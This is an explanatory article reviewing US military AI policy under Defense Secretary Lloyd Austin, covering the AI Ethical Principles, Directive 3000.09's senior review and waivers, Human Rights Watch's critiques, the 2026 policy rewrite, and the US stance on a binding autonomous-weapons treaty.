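# Criticisms of US military AI policy under Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, 2021–2025

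## What was US policy on military AI under Lloyd Austin, and who made it?

Lloyd Austin was US Secretary of Defense under President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025. Under him, the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, tried to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into the armed forces faster than before and promised to do so responsibly. Arms-control campaigners and scholars criticized the department's rules as too weak to enforce, and wanted the United States to accept a binding treaty on weapons that choose their own targets. Technologists and some members of Congress criticized the department for adopting AI too slowly.

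Austin set out his position on 13 July 2021, in a speech at a summit hosted by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense. The military's media service posted a video of the speech (DVIDS, *Austin Speaks at AI Technology Summit*, 2021), and the department's news service reported it at length (Lopez, *Ethics Key to DoD AI Development*, 2021). Austin called China the "pacing challenge", meaning the rival against which the department measures itself, and said that China's leaders intended to dominate AI by 2030. He said the United States would compete to win, but would "do it the right way" and would not "cut corners on safety, security or ethics". He denied that responsibility had to come at the expense of results.

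*SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'*, in the trade publication Breaking Defense, quotes a slightly more guarded passage from Austin. He acknowledged "the pressures and the tensions" and conceded that judging the legal and ethical implications of new technology takes time. He also made his most concrete promise, that the department would "immediately adjust, improve, or even disable" any AI system that was not behaving as intended.

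The department then had more than 600 AI projects. Those Austin described included Project Salus, which predicted shortages of water, medicine and supplies during the COVID pandemic, and Pathfinder, which combines data from military, commercial and government sensors to detect threats in the air. Neither is a weapon, but the arguments over the policy have mostly been about weapons. On weapons, Austin offered general principles that he had inherited.

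### The AI Ethical Principles

Those principles are five in number, and the department adopted them on 21 February 2020, eleven months before Austin took office. His predecessor Mark Esper was then secretary. As The Diplomat reported in *US Department of Defense Adopts Artificial Intelligence Ethical Principles* (2020), Esper had received the recommendations on which they rest in October 2019 from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. Austin's deputy, Kathleen Hicks, restated them in a memorandum of 26 May 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. In plain words:

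- Responsible: people use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and they remain answerable for how the department develops and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, such as a recognition system that makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another.
- Traceable: the staff concerned understand how a system works and how its makers built it, and they can audit its methods, data and documentation.
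- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within that use for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: engineers design systems so that it is possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

The principles apply to all of the department's AI, at any scale, in the back office as well as in combat. Because they have to cover payroll software as well as missiles, they cannot go into much detail about missiles. Losey (2021), in *Austin: AI Is Crucial for Military*, a Military.com report on the speech, observed that the principles offer general concepts and no specific rules for AI in weapons. Losey added that senior officials had repeatedly declined to accept restrictions on what AI may decide, even in lethal action, arguing that constraints could stop the United States from keeping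 up with rivals who were quickly developing their own AI weapons.

Austin's promise to disable misbehaving systems went further than the fifth principle, "Governable," which requires only that the department be able to switch a system off. The department's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons repeated the principles in their 2020 wording, without Austin's promise.

The principles are also easy to undo because a secretary adopted them by memorandum, without Congress. In January 2026 Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, rejected one of the five by name when he told an audience at a SpaceX facility in Texas, "Gone are the days of equitable AI" (techdatorom, *Hegseth Vows to Purge Woke Influences from Military AI Development*, 2026).

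### From the memorandum to Replicator

Hicks's memorandum, issued seven weeks before Austin's speech, was the first step in turning the principles into procedure. In it, Hicks put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's hub for AI, in charge of coordination and set up a working council of colonels and civilians of similar rank. Its members came from the military services, the inspector general's office and the department's lawyers. The council was to produce a plan with actions, timelines and, where possible, ways of measuring progress. Hicks wanted the final version within 150 days, by late October 2021.

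The department published the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in 2022. On 25 January 2023 it reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) described this as the first major update since 2012. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of commitments that are not legally binding. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

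The White House also helped make the policy. Biden issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI in October 2023 and a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. In a speech that day, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that applying AI would "define the future" and that the country had to develop new capabilities again.

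### Who was responsible for what

Hicks, not Austin, approved the revised *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which originated in the office of the under secretary for policy. The Secretary has almost no part in running it. Some autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development and again before fielding, a procedure known as senior review. Requests go to the emerging capabilities policy office. Michael Horowitz, its director in June 2023, also spoke for the policy in public (Clark, *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*, 2023). The Deputy Secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent.

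The timing of the directive's update was partly routine. The department's press statement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, cited the requirement to reissue directives within certain periods, as well as changes in the world and in the department's own organization. The old text was ten years old. The department did not present the new one as a change of course. Its own reporter, Garamone (2023), wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core "remains unchanged". That core goes back to a working group that Paul Scharre, now at the think tank CNAS, led in 2012, according to the introduction to his annotated edition of the directive (2023). Hicks also claimed continuity in October 2024, when she defended the department's record in a speech that JBSA News reported. She spoke of work "over the last dozen years", a period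 that goes back to the first directive and covers three presidencies.

Austin's own approvals dealt more with operations. He told the commission that in the spring of 2021 he had approved a Joint Warfighting Concept, the military's general idea of how its services would fight together, and that AI could play a critical part in all four of its areas: joint fires, command and control, logistics under attack, and information advantage. So Austin set the direction and the demand for AI, while his deputy, Hicks, wrote or approved most of the rules. He was still responsible for those rules, because Hicks worked for him and nothing suggests that he wanted stricter ones.

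It is harder to hold Austin responsible for US resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons. States have debated these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the US delegation represents the whole government, not just the Defense Department. The US position also predates his term. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a US statement there of 25 September 2020, four months before he took office, as an example of repeated American objections to the word "control". In December 2021, the US delegation proposed a voluntary code of conduct in place of new law. A defense secretary can influence such positions, but only a president can take the country into a treaty, with the Senate's consent.

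Human Rights Watch's review of the directive mentions neither Austin nor Hicks. The organization addresses the department and the United States, and it makes three recommendations. Only the first, that reviews be transparent and waivers rare, was within the department's power. The second calls for national law and policy that include prohibitions, and the third for a new treaty. Human Rights Watch also objects that the directive does not cover the CIA, the police or border agencies, which no secretary of defense could have changed. This is only one organization, but its review suggests that critics object mainly to a US policy that Austin inherited and continued, and much less to Austin himself.

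### Autonomous weapons and the human role

Both sides define autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that can attack without a person's input is autonomous even if someone is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

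The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be fine. The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. A homing missile that a crew fires at one formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches an area for any tank of a given model and attacks what it finds is autonomous.

Neither definition mentions AI. A weapon with fairly simple sensors and a fixed program could meet the first. Conversely, much military AI is not a weapon. *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (Associated Press, 2020) gives the example of systems that scan aerial imagery for targets. The AI Ethical Principles cover such software wherever the department uses it, but Directive 3000.09 covers it only if it is part of a weapon system.

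The dispute begins with the directive's requirement that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase, and neither version defines "appropriate". Before development, reviewers must check for this judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes" for the weapon, which suggests that people can exercise it while planning an attack. A commander who knows the area, the enemy and the weapon, and who decides to launch the tank-hunting missile, might therefore satisfy the standard without seeing any of the tanks it hits.

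Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control" instead. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental act of judging and the physical act of preventing harm. On that view, the commander's decision to launch may not be enough if nobody can intervene once the missile is searching for a target. But in 2023 the department deleted several references to control. At a briefing for civil society groups that January, an unnamed official said the term had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment, and that removing it was "cleaner".

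The official had a point, since "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". The larger difference is over which weapons to prohibit. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit any weapon that by its nature selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people, and to regulate the rest. The US standard prohibits no category in advance. The department's own officials decide, weapon by weapon, whether the level of human judgment is appropriate.

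### Two groups of critics

Human Rights Watch is the best documented of those who wanted firmer limits. It co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2012 and wrote its review of the directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association contributed some of the review's points. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, also wants a legally binding instrument. So does UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called weapons that could target and attack people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable".

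The advocates of faster AI adoption were closer to the department, and Austin was speaking at their conference. In its final report of March 2021, weeks after he took office, the National Security Commission on AI had urged the department and the intelligence agencies to become "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Federal News Network's coverage of the speech. A bipartisan congressional report of September 2020 went further, calling for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Both reports assessed the department as Austin inherited it.

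Austin largely agreed with critics who wanted the military to adopt AI faster. In remarks reported by VOA, he said AI was something the department "urgently needs to develop even further". He complained of a "sluggish pace of acquisition" and a culture of risk aversion, and said that some troops had the latest technology at home but worked on nearly obsolete laptops. He offered critics who wanted limits assurances about law and democratic values, but no rule that would exclude any weapon.

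People who wanted speed could also support the ethical principles. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission and had also led the Defense Innovation Board, the panel that recommended the five principles. He drew on both roles in his February 2021 Senate testimony, *Emerging Technologies and Defense*. The board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* called a competitive advantage in AI essential to national security and gave that as one of its reasons for recommending the principles. Austin's claim that responsibility and results go together was thus already the premise of the principles he defended. Campaigners doubted that principles written on that premise would ever stop a weapon the military wanted.

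## Did the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons constrain it?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, lets three senior officials refuse a weapon outright. On paper, it constrained how the department approved autonomous weapons much more than which ones it could have, because the department may build any lawful autonomous weapon that the right officials approve. The directive's practical effect is hard to judge because the public record does not name a single weapon that has passed or failed the review.

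### How senior review works

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the directive, senior review is the default for any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, even if it also has a mode in which an operator picks the targets. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at "materiel" (equipment, not people);
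- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

An "operator-supervised" weapon can fire without a person's permission, but a person can stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage. Exempt weapons still have to go through ordinary testing and legal review, and the department's acquisition rules must require a written record of why the exemption applies.

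Every other autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must all approve it before fielding.

A service can do research and early design without senior approval, because the requirement starts with formal development. In major programs, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision to begin engineering a weapon for production. In other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but sending a prototype into operational use does.

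Under Section 4.2, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in a case of "urgent military need". The clause sets no time limit and does not define urgency. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive's first version, expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver, but the 2023 version drops that exception.

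A weapon still needs a legal review under a waiver. The deputy secretary can waive only the requirements of section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, and paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the services to have lawyers check every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon against domestic and international law. A waiver also leaves in place the testing rules and the requirement to design for appropriate levels of human judgment, but the service no longer has to convince three senior officials that it has met those rules.

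### A hunting drone and a ship's gun

Suppose the Army wants a drone that will circle over part of the front for two hours, look for enemy rocket launchers and destroy any it recognizes. An operator chooses the area and the type of target but not the individual launchers, so the department would class the drone as autonomous. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone is used to attack rather than defend and its force is lethal.

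The Army can first consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a staff body that the 2023 directive created, on what problems to expect. Its request then goes to the under secretary for policy. Before development, the three officials must verify, among other things, that:

- commanders can exercise judgment over the use of force in the way the Army plans to use the drone;
- the drone will break off or seek new instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area;
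- the design and the plan of use account for risks to things that are not targets, such as a farm truck carrying pipes;
- the Army has a plan for realistic tests, and lawyers have done a preliminary review.

Once the Army has built the drone, the officials decide whether it can be fielded, based on results instead of plans. They require realistic tests that account for enemy countermeasures, and proof that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also check that operators have adequate training and clear procedures for switching it off, and that the full legal review is complete. If they refuse, the directive's flow chart ends with the words "Do not develop or field the system." If they approve but the Army later wants to use the drone in cities or against a very different kind of target, the Army needs both approvals again.

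An uncrewed ship might carry a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor ashore watches and can stop it. This gun is also an autonomous weapon, because it selects and engages its own targets. But paragraph 1.2.d.(3) exempts it from senior review at both stages, because missiles are materiel, the sailor supervises the gun, and it protects a deployed uncrewed vessel. In 2012 it would have needed approval, because the exemption for defensive weapons then covered only crewed platforms and installations.

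That exemption is broader than missile defense requires. In his line-by-line notes on the directive in *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023) pointed out that the exemption does not require the weapon to be used for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, as the rule for crewed ships does. Read literally, the exemption could cover a gun that fires at approaching boats, even crewed ones, because a boat with a crew is still equipment.

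### What Human Rights Watch objected to, and what the official answered

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic published their critique in February 2023, after the department's briefing on 30 January. The official who spoke at the briefing answered some of their points, but there is no recorded reply to the others.

Human Rights Watch called the directive's waiver a significant loophole, and Scharre, who is far friendlier to the directive, described it as in effect an "escape clause". He noticed that the 2012 text joined the officials who could request a waiver with "and", while the new text uses "or", so they no longer all need to agree. The objection was sound, and Congress has since addressed part of it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason,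 the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also applies to any successor directive, but it does not let Congress block a waiver.

Human Rights Watch also complained that it is unclear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is, or who decides. At the briefing, the official only restated the requirement. The US government gave a better answer in a 2018 paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons and situations. That is a fair reason to hold the ship's gun and the hunting drone to different standards, but it does not explain why the directive sets no minimum for either.

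The department has since added to the confusion. In a March 2026 note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person must weigh the conditions and choose to use the weapon, which may then act on its own. The standard does not require a human "in the loop", meaning one who selects the targets. Yet in June 2026 a department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is wrong, since much of the directive is about how to approve weapons that need no operator once activated. The official's error supports Human Rights Watch's criticism that the standard is unclear.

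The critics are mostly right that the department softened its wording. In 2012 it wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and in 2023 that these measures would "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre agrees that this is a softer requirement. The new phrase is arguably more honest, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but it leaves the department to decide how much confidence is enough. Human Rights Watch also objected that "shall" had become "will". That objection is weaker, because, as the official pointed out, the department's style guide forbids "shall". Autonomous weapons without an exemption still "must" have senior approval, so the central obligation was not weakened.

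The argument over "unintended engagement" is more evenly balanced. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the department would no longer count, for example, damage to civilian infrastructure that later harmed civilians. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition, which is hard to reconcile with the wording. But Human Rights Watch quoted only part of the new definition. The rest still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike that did excessive harm to bystanders would therefore still count, though lesser damage may no longer be covered.

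The official defended deleting the word "control" by saying the new text was "cleaner", and that defense works for the example Human Rights Watch chose. There, the department removed a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which means an enemy taking over the weapon. The 2023 text still addresses that danger as interference by unauthorized parties.

Human Rights Watch did not mention a change that matters more for control in the ordinary sense. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to select new targets if they lost communications. The 2023 directive drops this explicit design requirement. It relies instead on the rule that a weapon with any autonomous mode needs senior review, which would cover a drone built to select targets on its own when the enemy jams its radio.

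The official's weakest reply was on secrecy. In 2019 a department spokesperson had said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. When Human Rights Watch's side asked in 2023 whether that was still true, the official would not comment "on individual weapons systems". The official could have answered with a count of reviews, approvals and refusals, without identifying any weapon.

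The public still has no such count. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing, or had developed, lethal autonomous weapons. Members of Congress may know more, since the department must send the defense committees a report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons. From public information, it is unclear whether the review is strict enough to deter the services or whether the exemptions and definitions let them field the weapons they want without it.

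Human Rights Watch was also right that the directive does not bind the CIA. Inside the department, the directive has a similar gap for targeting software that is not part of a weapon system. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran in 2026. A stand-alone program of that kind needs no senior review, even if the people who approve its targets rely on it heavily.

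### A procedure, not a ban

The directive's drafters were not writing a prohibition, though much of this criticism judges it as one. Michael Horowitz, who had the job of updating it from 2022, has defended it as a procedure. When DefenseScoop asked in January 2023 why the directive leaves out cyber weapons, he said that other policies covered them and that the department saw no need to add them. A list of banned weapons would have been much harder to adapt to new technologies than a procedure, and in 2026 Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had written the directive to be adaptable.

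Independent experts also saw the revision as mainly procedural. They told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague review process into one officials could carry out, but added no major new limits on development. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, including a full-page flow chart. The clearer process helps program managers, but Michael Klare suggested to Human Rights Watch that more specific procedures might also speed up the development of autonomous weapons.

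Scharre thought the 2023 revision made substantive changes to the rules. The 2012 version required an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within a time that matched the commander's intentions. The 2023 version also limits the attack to a geographic area, and Scharre concluded that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography". Human Rights Watch welcomed this change too. Scharre considered the rule on modified weapons especially consequential, because a service can no longer get approval for a modest system and then change its algorithms, targets or surroundings without seeking approval again. He also welcomed the new check on risks to non-targets.

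Scharre led the 2012 working group, so he is not a neutral judge of the new text, but he noted its softer wording and wider exemptions as well as its new limits. Those limits are real but modest. The directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a commander can plan for a weapon to search a very large area for targets if the reviewers accept it.

### The 2026 rewrite

The directive was also only department policy, which a later administration could change without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump gave the secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a review of it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He complained that previous administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy", and he rescinded Biden's national security memorandum on AI.

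Trump did not specify which safeguards should be removed. He required AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The public text does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It also contains no rule on autonomous weapons for the CIA, although the agency's director was among the recipients.

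A week later Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to object. He defended the directive, which Human Rights Watch had found inadequate, as a set of "rigorous procedures". His arguments were largely military. Weapons fielded in haste could kill American or allied troops as well as civilians, and host countries might respond by closing bases or airspace. An adversary who understood this could manipulate such a weapon to cause such an incident. Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including whether the department's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

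Horowitz was calmer, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons and that Congress now had an opportunity to codify the human role in the use of force.

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 that would write the directive's review process into law, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A president could then no longer abolish the review by memorandum. The text, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also draws on proposals by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment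 in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but attached conditions to it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These conditions come closer to what campaigners mean by control than anything in the 2023 directive. The hunting drone might not meet them if it flew out of radio contact.

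Even so, the only outright ban on weapons use that Liang describes is on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the department. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging lawmakers to include such rules in the final act.

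Trump's deadline fell on 3 September 2026. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still arguing over what the update should contain. The department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. If it has changed the text privately, a law from Austin's time requires it to tell the defense committees within 30 days. Preparations for using the weapons are moving faster. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department wants a new command for autonomous warfare to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

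## Should the United States have accepted a binding treaty?

A treaty would have been harder for a later president to rewrite than Directive 3000.09, but the Biden administration never had a treaty on autonomous weapons to accept or reject. It opposed opening negotiations and offered voluntary commitments instead, chiefly the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Its argument for waiting was reasonable in early 2023, but it never specified when the waiting should end, and its successor has since asked for five more years.

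### Talks that one state can stop

The CCW is a framework agreement with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become the sixth. Its members began informal talks on the subject in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, according to a note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). The group decides by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. By 2023 a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument, but the group had agreed on little beyond eleven guiding principles and some non-binding conclusions about existing law.

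A state that dislikes a proposed protocol has a second protection, because a protocol binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States could therefore have let negotiations begin, fought over every clause and still stayed out of the result. Instead, it resisted opening negotiations. In 2021, *Areas of Alignment*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, urged the CCW's review conference that December to mandate treaty negotiations, and said states should choose another forum if it did not. The US delegation proposed its code of conduct instead, and the conference opened no negotiations. In March 2022 the United States joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in submitting a set of principles and good practices, known as the joint proposal.

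### What the Political Declaration asks of states

The United States launched the Declaration on 16 February 2023 at a summit in The Hague and revised it that November. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the revised text with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop it. Its ten measures ask states to adopt principles for responsible military AI and to:

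- take steps such as legal reviews to keep its use lawful, and consider how it could better protect civilians;
- have senior officials oversee "high-consequence" applications, including weapons;
- minimize unintended bias, and take appropriate care in development and use;
- give each system a defined purpose, test it for that purpose throughout its life, and check that systems which keep learning have not lost safety features;
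- let their own defense personnel audit methods, data and documentation;
- train users to know a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

Endorsing states also promise to carry out these measures, announce their commitment, and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. The Declaration covers all military AI but does not prohibit any of it.

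The February version had twelve principles and called for "human control and involvement" over all aspects of nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* (2023). Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, found that the November revision had dropped the nuclear provision and added the material on automation bias and civilian protection. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons, which weakened the Declaration more than it changed US policy, since the principle remained in the Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of its nuclear policy. Kahn urged the nuclear powers to make a separate commitment and thought it could be "an easy win", because the United States, Britain and France already followed the principle in practice.

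By late October 2023 the United States had not announced any endorsements of its declaration by other states. Counting the United States itself, there were 32 endorsing states on 1 November and 46 by the middle of the month, when Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* reported the new total. The number rose to 51 in January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024), and to 54 at the endorsers' first meeting that March, which Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) summarized. China had not endorsed the declaration as of November 2023, as Wang noted in the South China Morning Post. Austria, a leading advocate of a treaty, agreed to help chair the working groups, so at least one government saw no contradiction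 in supporting both the declaration and a treaty.

### What the critics found missing

In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare called the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but objected that they were not formal rules, so any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity".

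The Declaration's defenders hardly dispute this. Steene and Jenks write that it adds no obligations under international law, and that the measure on audits is not meant to give outsiders access. Kahn argues that it works as a confidence-building measure, like the hotline between Washington and Moscow or the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which reduced the risk that one side would misread the other. But those arrangements included the United States' main rival. China did not join the Declaration, and the hosts of the summit in The Hague had not invited Russia.

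Events since have mostly supported Klare. According to Steene and Jenks, the Declaration's measure on bias is based on the "equitable" principle, which Hegseth rejected in January 2026. His remark does not prove that the department has stopped checking for bias, but if it did stop, the other endorsing states would have no legal ground for complaint. Governments break treaties too, but one that wants to be free of a treaty has to withdraw openly or be accused of breaking the law.

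In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticized the Declaration for containing no prohibitions, whereas the joint proposal recognized that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The group called this "a significant step backwards" from the US government's own position. It also criticized the lack of limits on how long or over what area a weapon may operate. This criticism is especially strong because the department had written both kinds of limit into its directive only three weeks earlier.

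Calling it a retreat was less fair. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was meant to complement the joint proposal, and that the department hoped countries would endorse both. In May 2023 the United States and its partners, now including Poland, went further and submitted draft articles with explicit prohibitions. *Submission of the United States of America*, sent to the UN in 2024, quotes the articles, which would bar states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible.

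These prohibitions would change little, because existing law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, and the drone that hunts rocket launchers would pass all three tests.

In 2025, Human Rights Watch renewed its call for a treaty prohibiting weapons without meaningful human control and weapons that target people (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It warned that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets, discriminate against vulnerable groups and leave nobody accountable when an attack goes wrong.

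The Biden administration rejected "control" as the test, and in its submission it gave a better reason than the official who had called the directive's deletions "cleaner". An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike has control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. An Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground removes control from the pilot but does what the pilot wants. These examples show that control does not guarantee judgment and that less control is sometimes safer, but not that an operator can do without the power to stop an attack on people. Campaigners ask for *meaningful* control in order to exclude reflexive button-pressing.

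The administration also argued on humanitarian grounds that a ban might keep armies using "dumb" weapons when more precise ones would kill fewer civilians. It cited the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems, which have selected and engaged targets for decades without legal controversy. These are strong examples against a ban on all autonomy, though Patriot's record includes a friendly-fire incident in 2003. They are weaker against Human Rights Watch's narrower proposal, since both systems mainly defend against missiles and aircraft and do not target individual people.

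### The State Department's reply

In late February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. Breaking Defense asked the US State Department whether the call was helpful. In early March, the department replied in writing that it was "not the right time" to begin.

The department wrote that states in the Geneva talks still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It argued that opening a negotiation under those conditions would be irresponsible because it would probably fail. It said the experts should first clarify how the principles of international humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons, since everyone agreed that they apply.

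The department offered the joint proposal as a foundation for that work. It argued that drafting a treaty would require the same work, so states that wanted a treaty should support the proposal, if only as an intermediate step. They could also put its good practices into effect without waiting for a treaty.

In the rest of its reply, the department defended the Declaration, which was independent of the Geneva talks and covered many military uses of AI beyond weapons. The United States had committed itself to all of the Declaration's practices and had published policies for implementing them. The department contrasted this openness with the "opaque policies of Russia and China".

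The point about breadth was sound. The AI that helped US forces select targets in Iran in 2026 was not an autonomous weapon, and a treaty limited to such weapons might not have covered it. But this is a reason to adopt other measures alongside a treaty rather than in place of one.

### Did "clarify first" answer the critics?

States disagreed over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A broad definition could include an old landmine. Breaking Defense cited a Chinese proposal so narrow that it covered only indiscriminate lethal systems that no human oversees or can shut off. A state could support a ban under that definition and give up almost nothing. A treaty negotiation in March 2023 might well have stalled early over the definition.

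Yet states usually settle definitions by negotiating. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, called the demand for an agreed definition "a red herring" for states that did not want action. That is too sweeping for the United States, which had a workable definition in its directive. But having that definition also undercuts the US case for delay. Within about ten weeks of the State Department's reply, the United States and six partners had drafted articles on which weapons to prohibit and how the law applied to the others. They had done much of the clarifying themselves, and the main open question was whether the articles should be binding.

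If the articles merely restated existing law, making them binding would have done the United States little harm. The United States could fairly reply that such a treaty would also have achieved little, but that would mean the lack of agreed definitions was not its main reason for refusing.

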